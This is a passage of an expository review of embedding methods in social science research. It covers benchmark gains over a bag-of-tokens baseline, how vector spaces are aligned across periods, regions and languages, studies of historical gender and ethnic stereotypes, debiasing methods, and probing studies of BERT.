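Sun and colleagues conclude that even the best embeddings achieve "only marginal improvements" over the baseline. Their figures support this for some models and tests, but not in general. The eight smaller models, with up to 435 million parameters, averaged between 64.8 and 69.8 per cent, and the lowest of these scores was a marginal 3 points above the baseline. GTE-Qwen, which has 7.6 billion parameters, gained 13 points, eliminating about a third of the baseline's errors. By test, the largest gains were 24 points for implicature and 30 for political bias, but under 8 for implicit hate speech and under 5 for social bias.

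Some of the averages also hide problems with the tests. On the sarcasm part of the implicature set, which is one of ten, the bag-of-tokens baseline was right 12.5 per cent of the time, while random guessing scored 51. A method that ignored sarcasm would score about 50, so a result this low suggests a quirk in the data, such as nearly identical texts with opposite labels. If the baseline had scored at chance on that part, its implicature average would have been about 60, and the best model's gain over it would have been 20 points instead of 24.

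Presupposition has the opposite problem. In one of its two parts, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 85.2 per cent. They probably always gave the more common answer, since the score for random guessing implies that one answer is correct in more than 80 per cent of cases. That part can hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. In the other part, the best model scored 91.4 per cent and the bag of tokens 66.9 per cent. This difference of 24.5 points is twice as large as the average for the whole set suggests.

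Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results to training. Developers usually train embedding models to match questions with relevant passages, or sentences with paraphrases, and neither task requires a model to represent what a speaker implies. Turning a language model into an embedding model may also discard information that the original had. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because the 14 models differ in size and design as well as in training. Sun and colleagues also argue that embeddings shouldn't just be fast and leave implied meaning to language models, because a search system discards most texts on the basis of their embeddings, and a language model that runs after the search may never receive the relevant ones.

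The baseline is more informative than the models about single words, because it ignores order and context and can use only which words a text contains. It achieved about four-fifths of the best model's advantage over random guessing on implicit hate speech and about two-thirds on stance, but only a quarter on implicature and a fifth on political bias in news. Writers who support a politician evidently choose different words from those who oppose the same politician, and much of the hate speech labelled "implicit" can be recognised from its vocabulary.

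A strong score for a bag of tokens shows that word choice is informative, but not that word embeddings contain the information. The baseline treats "horrible" and "dreadful" as unrelated, so a classifier has to learn from labelled examples what each of them indicates. A static vector could reflect the difference in stance if words typical of one stance also occur in similar contexts.

A weak score also doesn't mean that the meaning depends on how words combine. A text embedding reflects context, but it also starts with information about which words are alike, and either could explain its lead on political bias. So could the style of particular publishers, if their articles appeared in both the training and test data. Sun and colleagues didn't include an average of word2vec or GloVe vectors, which would help separate these explanations because it uses similarities between words but ignores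 their order.

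## Comparing vectors across periods, places and languages

When an algorithm trains on texts from many groups together, each word's vector averages over how those groups use it. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the texts by decade, country or language and training the same algorithm separately on each part. They can then compare the same words across the resulting models, which Matsui and Ferrara list among the methods that social scientists use. Because the settings stay the same, differences between the models should come from the texts. If "nurse" is closer to "she" in vectors from the 1950s than in those from the 1990s, people probably changed how they wrote about nurses.

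Because the researcher supplies the labels, a positive result is only weak evidence about vectors trained on undivided text. Texts can also differ for reasons that have little to do with culture, and training adds random differences between the vectors.

### Why separate spaces do not line up

Skip-gram's training formula uses the word and context vectors only through their dot products. Applying the same rotation to all the vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the text equally well. Training starts from random numbers, so which of these equivalent versions a run produces is a matter of chance.

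In the invented tax example, "death tax" was (3, 2) and "estate tax" was (3, 0). A quarter turn moves them to (−2, 3) and (0, 3). The cosine between the two phrases is still 0.83, but the cosine between the old and new vectors for "death tax" is 0, because 3 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 0. A researcher who compared the old and new vectors directly would conclude that the phrase's meaning had changed completely.

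One remedy is to rotate one space onto the other. The researcher takes words that occur in both, with vectors aᵢ in the first space and bᵢ in the second, and finds the rotation R that minimises

Σ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|²

Once the two spaces are aligned, the remaining distance between a word's two vectors measures how differently the two communities use it. A rotation keeps all the angles within a space, but some researchers allow any linear map, which can also stretch the space. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a 2015 study by Tan and others that used such a map to show that words have different uses on Twitter and in Wikipedia. Both methods assume that most words have not shifted. If a large part of the vocabulary has shifted together, the alignment will hide some of that shift and make stable words appear to have moved.

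The other remedy is to measure distances within each space and compare only the results. Scores from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and positions on a gender axis work this way, so they need no alignment. But the reference words must keep the same meaning across the spaces. Writers once used "he" for people in general, and many stopped doing so in the late twentieth century. That alone could move "scientist" away from "he" without any change in what people thought of women.

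### Change that isn't there

Two spaces will also differ because each is an estimate from a limited amount of text. If "she" truly makes up 10 per cent of a word's contexts in both of two decades, the observed share will typically be off by 3 percentage points with 100 contexts per decade, and by 0.3 with 10,000. A rare word will therefore seem to move about ten times as far as one a hundred times as common.

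One proposed law of language change holds that frequent words change their meaning more slowly than rare ones. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) argued that testing such a law requires a control condition in which no change can have taken place. Shuffling the texts among the periods creates one, because every "decade" then contains the same mixture of periods. A real effect should appear in the dated texts and shrink or vanish in the shuffled ones. Dubossarsky and colleagues found that the link between frequency and change was largely an artefact of how the models represent words, and concluded that researchers can't use these representations to evaluate frequency as an independent factor.

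Results also depend on which documents are in the collection. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) trained four kinds of model on six fairly small collections: sports and music articles from the *New York Times*, opinions from two American appeals courts, and posts from two Reddit forums. They retrained each model on the same documents in a fixed order, then in random order, and finally on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample has as many documents as the original but draws them with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.

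In some cases, a word's ten nearest neighbours in one bootstrap sample included none of its ten nearest neighbours in another. Small collections and long documents made the problem worse. A defendant's name may occur dozens of times in one court opinion and nowhere else, so its neighbours depend heavily on whether the sample includes that opinion. Averaging over many samples makes the similarities more stable, and the spread among the samples provides an error bar. A difference of 0.05 between the 1950s and the 1990s means little if resampling the 1950s texts can shift the score by as much.

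### Regional English

Kulkarni, Perozzi and Skiena (2015), in *Freshman or Fresher?*, built a control of this kind into their study of regional English. They used 11 million tweets from the United States, Britain, India and Australia, 7 million tweets from American states, and samples of 30 million five-word phrases from American and British books. Instead of training separate spaces and aligning them, they gave each word one vector shared by all regions, δ(w), and a small correction for each region r:

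φᵣ(w) = δ(w) + δᵣ(w)

The shared part keeps the vectors for all regions in the same coordinates. The corrections start at zero, so a word with little text from some region stays near its shared vector. The score for a word is one minus the cosine between its vectors for two regions. To estimate the scores that chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the region labels among the texts, retrained the model, and repeated this many times. The last column of the table gives the range that covers 98 per cent of the scores from the shuffled texts.

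| Word | Comparison | Distance | Distance with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| theatre | American and British books | 0.607 | 0.004 to 0.007 |
| schedule | American and British books | 0.515 | 0.032 to 0.050 |
| main | American and Indian tweets | 0.691 | 0.048 to 0.074 |
| test | American and Indian tweets | 0.572 | 0.030 to 0.061 |

The control also removed false positives. "Hand" seemed to have different uses in several American states, but its scores fell within the range that shuffling produced.

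These differences are large and reliable, but most of them concern what a word refers to. A "test" in India is often a five-day cricket match. "Main" in an Indian tweet may be the Hindi word for "I", and "buffalo" in New York is usually the city. "Theatre" comes closer to a cultural difference, since it lies near other fields of study in American books and near opera and studios in British ones. Kulkarni and colleagues found "freshman", the example in their title, by counting how often each country uses the word, not by comparing vectors. The study therefore shows that the design can detect regional usage, but offers little evidence about connotation.

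They also measured the distance between British and American English in books from 1900 to 2005 and found that it shrank. For instance, "acts" was mainly a legal term in British books before the 1950s, then moved towards the American use, as in "acts of vandalism". However, the measure covers only words that differed significantly in every period. This excludes words that began to differ later, so the result doesn't establish that the two dialects as a whole were converging.

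### A century of American print

Historians can't survey people from 1910, which makes old texts attractive as a substitute. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used nine sets of skip-gram vectors, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, which other researchers had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). They averaged the vectors for words such as "he" and "him" into one point, did the same for "she" and "her", and scored each word w by its distances from the two:

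score(w) = |w − men| − |w − women|

A positive score means the word is closer to the words for women. The calculation uses only one decade's space, so no alignment is necessary.

To check the scores, they compared those of occupation words with the share of women in each occupation in the census. The two correlated significantly in every decade, and the relationship hardly changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12 per cent women in each decade. The average score for occupations also moved towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these occupations. The comparisons within each decade are better evidence than this trend, because any two quantities that rise over the same forty years will look related.

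Garg and colleagues then asked whether vectors reflect employment or beliefs about employment. For occupations in the Google News vectors, the scores correlated at about 0.81 with people's ratings of how stereotypically female each job is, and at about 0.64 with women's actual share of the jobs. When a regression included both, only the ratings remained significant. This suggests the vectors reflect the stereotype more than the workforce. But the researchers had to match census categories to single words by hand, and errors in that matching would also weaken the relationship between the census figures and the scores in a joint regression.

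The only outside check on the adjective results was a set of ratings from 1977 and 1990, which correlated significantly with the vectors for the 1970s and 1990s. Adjectives about intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", were at first strongly associated with men and became less so, especially after the 1960s. Adjectives about appearance showed no significant trend. Garg and colleagues compared the adjectives' gender scores between every pair of decades and found a sharp break between the 1960s and the 1970s, which they link to the women's movement.

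They applied the same method to 20 Asian surnames, most of them Chinese, comparing them with white surnames. In 1910 the adjectives closest to the Asian names included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", and in 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". The association with words for outsiders weakened steadily throughout the century. Attitudes may well have softened, but the association would also have weakened if Asian names had simply become more common in print, because rare names tend to lie near negative words, as van Loon and colleagues argued. Separating the two explanations would require controlling for how often the names occur.

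A change in what publishers printed could also look like a change in attitudes. Suppose that "she" consistently makes up 3 per cent of the contexts of "clever" in fiction and 1 per cent in journalism. If fiction falls from 60 to 30 per cent of the corpus, the overall figure falls from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, and "clever" becomes more closely associated with men although its use within each genre has not changed. Balancing the corpus by genre, as was attempted for these historical vectors, removes the most obvious shifts of this kind. The timing of the changes is also some evidence against this explanation. Associations with Russian names shifted abruptly in the 1950s and those with Asian names in the 1960s and 1980s, while those with Hispanic names changed gradually. A sudden change in the mixture of books would probably have affected all the groups at once. Neither the balancing nor the timing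 rules out an effect from the decline of "he" as a word for everybody, which would change only the gender results.

In *School, Studying, and Smarts*, Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell (2023) examined gender and education more closely, using 200 million words of American print from 1930 to 2009, a period when women caught up with men in education and then overtook them. According to *学校，勉強，知性*, Morikawa's (2025) Japanese-language review of the study, the researchers took their texts from COHA, divided them into 13 overlapping 20-year windows, trained a model on each, and measured the cosine between words about education and a gender axis.

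| Words about | Around 1940 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling ("school", "education") | neutral | feminine by 1955 |
| Studying ("study") | neutral | feminine by 1975 |
| Social skills ("cooperation") | feminine | feminine throughout |
| Problem behaviour | masculine | masculine throughout |
| Intelligence ("genius", "smart") | slightly feminine | masculine by 1990 |
| Lack of intelligence ("foolish") | feminine | masculine by 1990 |

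The trends for intelligence and studying were almost perfect mirror images. Boutyline and colleagues infer that as women did better at school, people reinterpreted their success in a way that preserved the old hierarchy, seeing women as hard workers and men as naturally gifted. The mirror image is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 20 years, so the 13 points cover only four separate periods, and any two smooth trends in opposite directions will appear to mirror each other.

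This result conflicts with the previous one, in which words for intelligence moved towards women. The two studies used different word lists, corpora and measures, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The word lists may matter because "genius" and "smart" are not the same kind of praise as "logical" and "thoughtful". *The Cinderella Complex*, a study of films and books, cites an analysis of 16 American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 in which people came to think more highly of women's competence and intelligence. That fits the trend Garg and colleagues found, but it doesn't refute the other study, because people may tell a pollster that women are intelligent and still write "genius" mostly about men.

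Another possible explanation for the drift of "stupid" and similar words towards men is that the words have become harsher in tone. Zhu (2025) suggests this in *Explaining Gendered Language Through Embedding Approximation*, after examining the individual context words and sentences behind the drift. If people use harsh words more readily about men, the words would become more masculine even if nobody thought men less intelligent. The vectors would then reflect a pragmatic change in how people insult each other, which could be mistaken for a change in a stereotype. Researchers can't distinguish the two using a gender axis alone, so they have to go back to the sentences.

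The general decline in gender associations has broader support than either result about intelligence. Jones and colleagues, in *Stereotypical Gender Associations*, used vectors from English books for every decade from 1800 to 2000. They found that the links between men and careers or science, and between women and family or the arts, weakened but didn't disappear. Such associations don't depend on one kind of text. Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, found them consistently in both children's and adults' language, in collections totalling more than 65 million words.

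### Gender associations in 25 languages

Researchers can check word vectors more directly with living speakers than with old books. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used Implicit Association Test (IAT) results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries, which measured how strongly they linked men with careers and women with family. Native speakers translated the test's words into the main language of nearly every country, and the researchers used fastText vectors to calculate a score much like WEAT's for each language.

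People tended to link men with careers more strongly in languages whose vectors also made that link more strongly. The correlation was 0.48 across 25 languages with vectors from Wikipedia, and 0.50 across 20 languages with vectors from film and television subtitles. These estimates are rough because the samples include so few languages, and the 95 per cent interval for the first runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The vectors did not significantly predict people's answers to direct questions about how they associated men and women with career and family.

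Countries with older populations also had stronger implicit associations, so age might explain the correlation. But the figures that Lewis and Lupyan publish imply that holding age constant would lower it only from 0.48 to about 0.43. Related languages are a harder problem, because Danish, Swedish and Norwegian count as three cases although they share much of their history and culture.

Translation can also distort these comparisons. Many Wikipedia articles and subtitles were first written in another language, so a Finnish corpus may contain associations from English. When Lewis and Lupyan retrained their vectors on articles originally written in each language, the correlation rose to 0.60. The rise is well within the margin of error, but the retraining shows that translated text didn't create the result.

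Grammatical gender could distort the vectors more seriously. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine and takes the same article and adjective endings as "mujer" (woman). The two words therefore share many contexts, although Spanish speakers don't think of tables as women. A gender score for Spanish nouns will partly measure this agreement. To limit this effect, when a word had both masculine and feminine forms, Lewis and Lupyan compared only words of the same grammatical gender, pairing "hombre" (man) with "niños" (children, masculine) and "mujer" with "niñas" (children, feminine). That doesn't help with nouns that have only one form, such as the feminine "boda" (wedding) and the masculine "salario" (salary).

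Speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender did not differ significantly on the IAT from speakers of the other 13, though the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Associations were stronger among speakers of languages in which more of 20 occupations had separate words for men and women, like "waiter" and "waitress" (a correlation of 0.57). In the Wikipedia vectors, languages with more such pairs had much more strongly gendered occupation words (0.77). This is almost automatic, because a word that refers only to women will occur near other words for women. But the number of pairs was only weakly related to the career and family score (0.18), so it can explain little of the original correlation.

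Another study, which the British Psychological Society describes, did find more gender prejudice in languages with grammatical gender, even after controlling for economic development and the gender gap. Those controls account for differences between societies, but not for agreement between articles, adjectives and nouns, which could raise the scores directly.

The best way to rule out both grammar and translation is to compare two communities that speak the same language. In a preregistered analysis, Lewis and Lupyan compared British and American English, using equal amounts of text from each country and 31 association tests on topics ranging from career and family to opposites like hot and cold. Where the American vectors showed the stronger association, American participants tended to as well. The correlation across the 31 tests was only 0.3, which chance alone would produce about one time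 in ten, but a model that used the scores of all 27,045 test sessions gave a clearer result.

Lewis and Lupyan acknowledge that these findings don't show whether people learn stereotypes from language or language reflects stereotypes they already have. Either way, the vectors would encode cultural information.

*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023) extended the comparison to texts from more than 70 countries. In both Wikipedia and general web text, the links between men and careers, and between men and mathematics or science, were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. Lewis and Lupyan had also found stronger associations where national income was higher. Corpus size could explain part of this, because richer countries tend to produce more text, and larger corpora give less noisy vectors, which make any association clearer.

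### Which meanings match across languages

In all these studies, the researchers chose an association in advance. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, asked more generally how closely words that dictionaries list as translations match in meaning. They compared words for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages from ten language families, using fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia.

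Their method compares distances within each space. For the English word "beautiful", it finds the 100 nearest neighbours among the concepts and measures their cosines with "beautiful". It then measures the cosines between "beau" and the French translations of those neighbours, and correlates the two lists. The cosine of "beautiful" with "colourful" is 0.55, while that of "beau" with "multicolore" is 0.22. "Love" and "delicate" are also closer to the English word than their translations are to the French one, and such differences lower the correlation. The method then repeats the process starting from the French neighbours, and averages the two correlations to get the word's alignment.

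The scores agree moderately with human judgement, with correlations of 0.33 for ratings of Dutch and English translations and 0.29 for Japanese and English. Numbers, words for time and close family terms matched best, scoring between about 0.5 and 0.8. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "move" 0.14 and "feather" 0.12. Concrete words did not match significantly better than abstract ones, which is surprising if words simply label things everyone can see. Thompson and colleagues think numbers and family terms align well because a few relations organise them tightly. For example, "five" stands in much the same relation to "ten" in any language that counts in tens.

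Noise accounts for some of the poor matches. Even between two English corpora, the average alignment was only 0.53, and the alignment for "rustle" was 0. But noise alone wouldn't make some pairs of languages match predictably better than others. Thompson and colleagues compared the alignments with a database of 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how a society gets its food and organises marriage. Languages of more similar cultures matched better, even after the researchers controlled for geographical distance and shared linguistic history and allowed for related languages not being independent cases. Culture, history and geography together accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in how well languages aligned.

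The link with culture was strongest for food and drink (0.29), time (0.27) and animals (0.26), and weakest for motion, basic actions, emotion and cognition. Societies that get their food in similar ways had more similar meanings for words about food, animals and farming. These results are consistent with the vectors reflecting ways of life, though the correlations are small. Some mismatches arise because a word has more than one meaning. Hungarian "hét" means both "seven" and "week", so it can't match "seven" perfectly however similar the cultures are.

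The result for concrete words may not hold in general. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. The study used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. The essays are a useful control because they are all in English, so differences in grammatical gender between the native languages can't directly affect the vectors. Both studies found that the differences between languages increase with cultural and geographical distance.

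### One model for many languages

The studies of different languages train a separate space for each one, which keeps their cultural associations separate. A multilingual language model processes all its languages with the same network, which could make their associations more alike. If the model learns that "beau" translates "beautiful", it may give the French word the English word's neighbours. A language with little training text would be most at risk, since the model has few examples of how its speakers use words.

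Research on static vectors doesn't establish whether one model preserves the attitudes of each community, and the evidence from contextual vectors is more limited. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (2024) proposed measures based on contextual embeddings, applied its analysis to 16 languages, and concluded that using newer language models could improve results substantially. However, it studied how similarly languages divide up meanings, which is not quite the same question.

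Thompson and colleagues' method would suit this question. A researcher could average a multilingual model's vectors for each word over many sentences in that word's language, then compare neighbours as they did. If the model merges cultures, translations should match more closely than they do in separately trained spaces, and the match should depend less on cultural similarity. The sentences would have to come from texts originally written in each language, because translated sentences would make the cultures look alike even if the model had not merged them.

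## Removing or changing the information to see what depends on it

Most of the studies so far measure vectors without altering them. In an intervention, researchers change the vectors, or the text they come from, to see what else changes. Suppose a search engine returns different articles for "death tax" and "estate tax". The reason might be the partisan slant of "death tax", its frequency, or the stories it occurs in. If an engineer removes the slant from the vectors and the two lists become alike, the ranking depended on whatever the engineer removed.

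If the lists stop differing after the engineer removes the slant, the slant may not have been the only cause, because removing one kind of information can damage others. If the lists stay different, the search engine may be using another copy of the slant, or the engineer may have removed only part of it. Attempts to remove gender from word vectors showed that partial removal is a common problem.

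### Taking out the gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove gender stereotypes from the Google News vectors without losing the difference between "mother" and "father". They took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and used principal components analysis to find the direction g that the differences within the pairs had in common. They then removed this direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition, and scaled the result back to length 1:

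w′ = ( w − (w·g) g ) / | w − (w·g) g |

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" removes the female component from "nurse" but keeps it in "mother". To decide which words to leave alone, it starts with 218 gendered words, chosen with the help of dictionary definitions, and trains a classifier to find more, for a total of 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million. A further step makes the two words in a pair identical apart from gender, so that "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". This loses a real distinction, since English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

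The method did well on its developers' own tests. A program generated 150 analogies based on "she" and "he", and ten people judged each one. The share of analogies that at least half the judges considered stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The program now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

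Two words can remain nearly as close after this operation as they were before. Suppose, as an invented example, that "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60 and that each has a component of −0.3 along the gender direction g. Gender then contributes (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 to the cosine. Removing it leaves 0.51, and rescaling the vectors to unit length divides that by 1 − 0.09, which gives 0.56.

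Removing the gender component matters more for words that have little in common except gender. If "receptionist" and "softball" had the same components along g but a cosine of 0.15, removal would lower the cosine to 0.07. In the real vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67 per cent of the two words' similarity to gender. They called such links indirect bias and acknowledged that they had no independent standard for measuring how much of it they had removed.

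Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested how much gender information remained in these vectors and in a second set made by Zhao and others. Zhao's group had altered GloVe's training to push gender into the last number of each vector, so that users could drop it. In one test, a clustering algorithm given no gender labels sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters. In the other, a classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words predicted the gender of 4,000 others. Both tests defined a word's gender by whether it had leaned male or female before debiasing, and both excluded words that are gendered by definition.

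| Vectors | Correctly clustered | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News, gender direction removed | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe, ordinary training | 100% | 98.65% |
| GloVe, gender number dropped | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so most of the gender information remained. The clustering method draws a flat boundary between its two groups, so some other direction still separated most of the words. This is less surprising because the gender axis accounts for so little of the variation in the Google News vectors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across occupations, the correlation between a word's original gender score and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

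Some of the surviving information is about topic. The most male words in the Google News vectors included "rookie", "training camp" and "teammates", and the most female ones included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "diets". A program could separate many of these words by distinguishing sport from clothing and the body. No method could remove that difference without losing much of what the words mean. Whether the clue is gender or topic hardly matters for fairness. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé-screening program could learn to favour men from such words without using the gender direction.

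### Separating topic from party

Removing one direction removes only the information in that direction. Webson and colleagues instead trained a network to remove whatever a probe could find. They aimed to turn each word2vec vector into two vectors, a denotation vector without partisan information and a connotation vector without topic information.

They used two probes on each new vector, one to predict the topic under discussion and one to predict the speaker's party. The network that produces denotation vectors tries to minimise

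L = σ(ℓ_topic) + σ(ℓ_party)

where ℓ_topic is the topic probe's error, ℓ_party measures how far the party probe's answers are from an even split between the parties, and σ is the same squeezing function as in skip-gram. Meanwhile, the party probe keeps training to predict the party as well as it can. This arrangement is called adversarial, because the network and the probe have opposite goals. The network for connotation vectors works the same way with topic and party exchanged. A last component has to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones. Without it, the networks kept only what helped the probes and discarded the rest of the meaning.

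The main source was the record of speeches in the US Congress from 1981 to 2011. When a speech mentioned a bill by its short title, the researchers assigned that bill and its policy topic to that speech and the next three speeches. This gave 381,847 sentences on 41 topics, along with each speaker's party.

For evaluation, they counted how many of each test word's ten nearest neighbours shared its label, which was either the party that used the word most or the topic in which it appeared most. The table shows the averages for strongly partisan words, where one party accounted for more than 70 per cent of the uses.

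| Share of neighbours | Original vectors | Denotation vectors | Connotation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used mostly by the same party | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Used mostly on the same topic | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The original vectors grouped words by party even though word2vec received no party labels. In the denotation vectors, neighbours matched better on topic but worse on party. If the original grouping had come only from the topics each party prefers, party matching should have improved too. The result was the same when the researchers replaced the 41 topics with the titles of 1,029 bills, so fine differences in subject are unlikely to explain all of the grouping. This is good evidence that ordinary word vectors carry partisan information beyond topic. The 0.98 is less informative, because the network was trained on party labels to group words by party.

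Results varied by word pair. The cosine between "estate tax" and "death tax" rose from 0.89 to 0.97 in the denotation vectors and fell to 0.05 in the connotation vectors, as it should for two partisan names for the same tax. But the cosine between "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", the pair in the paper's title, changed in the wrong direction in both, falling from 0.81 to 0.72 in the denotation vectors and rising to 0.95 in the connotation vectors.

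When Webson and colleagues used single-layer probes, training finished before most of the unwanted information was gone. A new four-layer probe then did as well on the supposedly cleaned vectors as on the originals, so they used four-layer probes throughout. Simple probes are useful for testing whether information has a simple form, but they can't confirm that it is gone, because they can miss information that is still there.

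The method depends heavily on topic labels. When the researchers trained it without them on congressional speeches, the share of same-party neighbours in the denotation vectors stayed at 0.71. It did work without them on articles from 383 news outlets, which the researchers had labelled as left, centre or right. Partisan language was more distinctive in these articles, and the share of neighbours with the same leaning fell from 0.66 to 0.40.

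They then built a search engine on the news vectors to see whether the separation changed its results. With the original vectors, 57 per cent of the top 100 articles for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets, and with the denotation vectors the results were almost evenly balanced. The search engine had therefore been using information that the separation removed. However, in a check of ten queries, the share of relevant articles among the top ten fell from 0.78 to 0.37. A search engine that ranks articles badly will also mix outlets of different leanings, so some of the balance may come from poor matching rather than the loss of partisan information.

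### Removing documents from the training text

Changing the training text can show where an association comes from. The direct way to measure one article's contribution is to delete it, train new vectors and repeat the association test, but doing this for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too long. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method for GloVe.

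When GloVe finishes training, the error for each word's vector is at its lowest point, so its slope is zero. Deleting an article changes some co-occurrence counts, so the slope at the old vector is no longer zero. Dividing the new slope by the curvature estimates how far away the new lowest point is. In one dimension, a slope of 0.4 and a curvature of 2 would move the vector by −0.2. The calculation is fast because it treats all of GloVe's other parameters as fixed and is done only for the words in the association test.

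The researchers applied it to 20 years of *New York Times* articles and to Simple English Wikipedia, then checked the estimates by deleting sets of articles and retraining. The estimated and actual changes agreed almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985 in every set-up. Targeted deletions changed the test result significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random deletions. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) accepts this as strong evidence that the shortcut is reliable.

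In the *Times* vectors, the association of men with science and women with the arts had an effect size of 1.14. Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, 0.07 per cent of the collection, reversed the association. The content of most of the influential articles plausibly explained their effect. For example, one that strengthened the association listed new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men, and one that weakened it described the obstacles facing women in astronomy. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, which supports Ethayarajh and colleagues' view that associations spread through shared contexts.

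Many of the influential articles contained "hers" or were about astronomy, and "hers" and "astronomy" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can move the vector of a rare word a long way, and the association test gives every word in a list equal weight. Brunet and colleagues regard this as an exploitable weakness of the test. It also means that the influence of 0.07 per cent of the articles on the test doesn't make them responsible for the newspaper's stereotypes. The articles influenced word2vec as well as GloVe. When the researchers deleted the top 10,000 articles, less than 1 per cent of the collection, and trained word2vec on the rest, its effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

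### Information that a task doesn't need

These experiments change the vectors or the text but give little evidence of whether a model that contains the information relies on it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) approached this question by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help the networks answer.

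A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences. It was 82.2 per cent accurate for a network that adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, compared with 82.4 per cent for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. The words that marked tense in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, so it could not have succeeded by memorising them.

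Most of this information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead and trained on the full set of ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent. By the same reasoning, a program built on GloVe will probably carry associations between occupations and gender even if its task involves neither. In an artificial task with strings of letters, the networks even retained information about whether a string contained a letter the researchers had inserted at random. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant detail.

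Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from BERT's vectors and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

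They tested six grammatical and naming properties on BERT's final vectors, in sentences where BERT could see the word it had to reproduce. Before they removed any property, BERT was right 94 per cent of the time. In 2025, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the tests with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives all results in per cent, including those from mean projection, one of the newer methods.

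| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal (2020) | Random control (2020) | Word prediction after removal (2025) | Random control (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | not tested | not tested |
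| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | not tested | not tested |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | not tested | not tested |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them didn't make predictions worse, so the last step of prediction evidently didn't depend on them. Earlier steps may, because predictions got somewhat worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed phrase boundaries from its middle layers. A property that is unused at one point in a model can therefore still be useful elsewhere in it.

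They also found almost no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much removing it hurt performance. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can decode accurately.

The large losses in 2020 are less convincing than they look. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers each, and the procedure removed up to 738 directions to erase grammatical relations. That left very little information of any kind, which is why the random control did almost as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original procedure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results don't show that BERT used either of the two.

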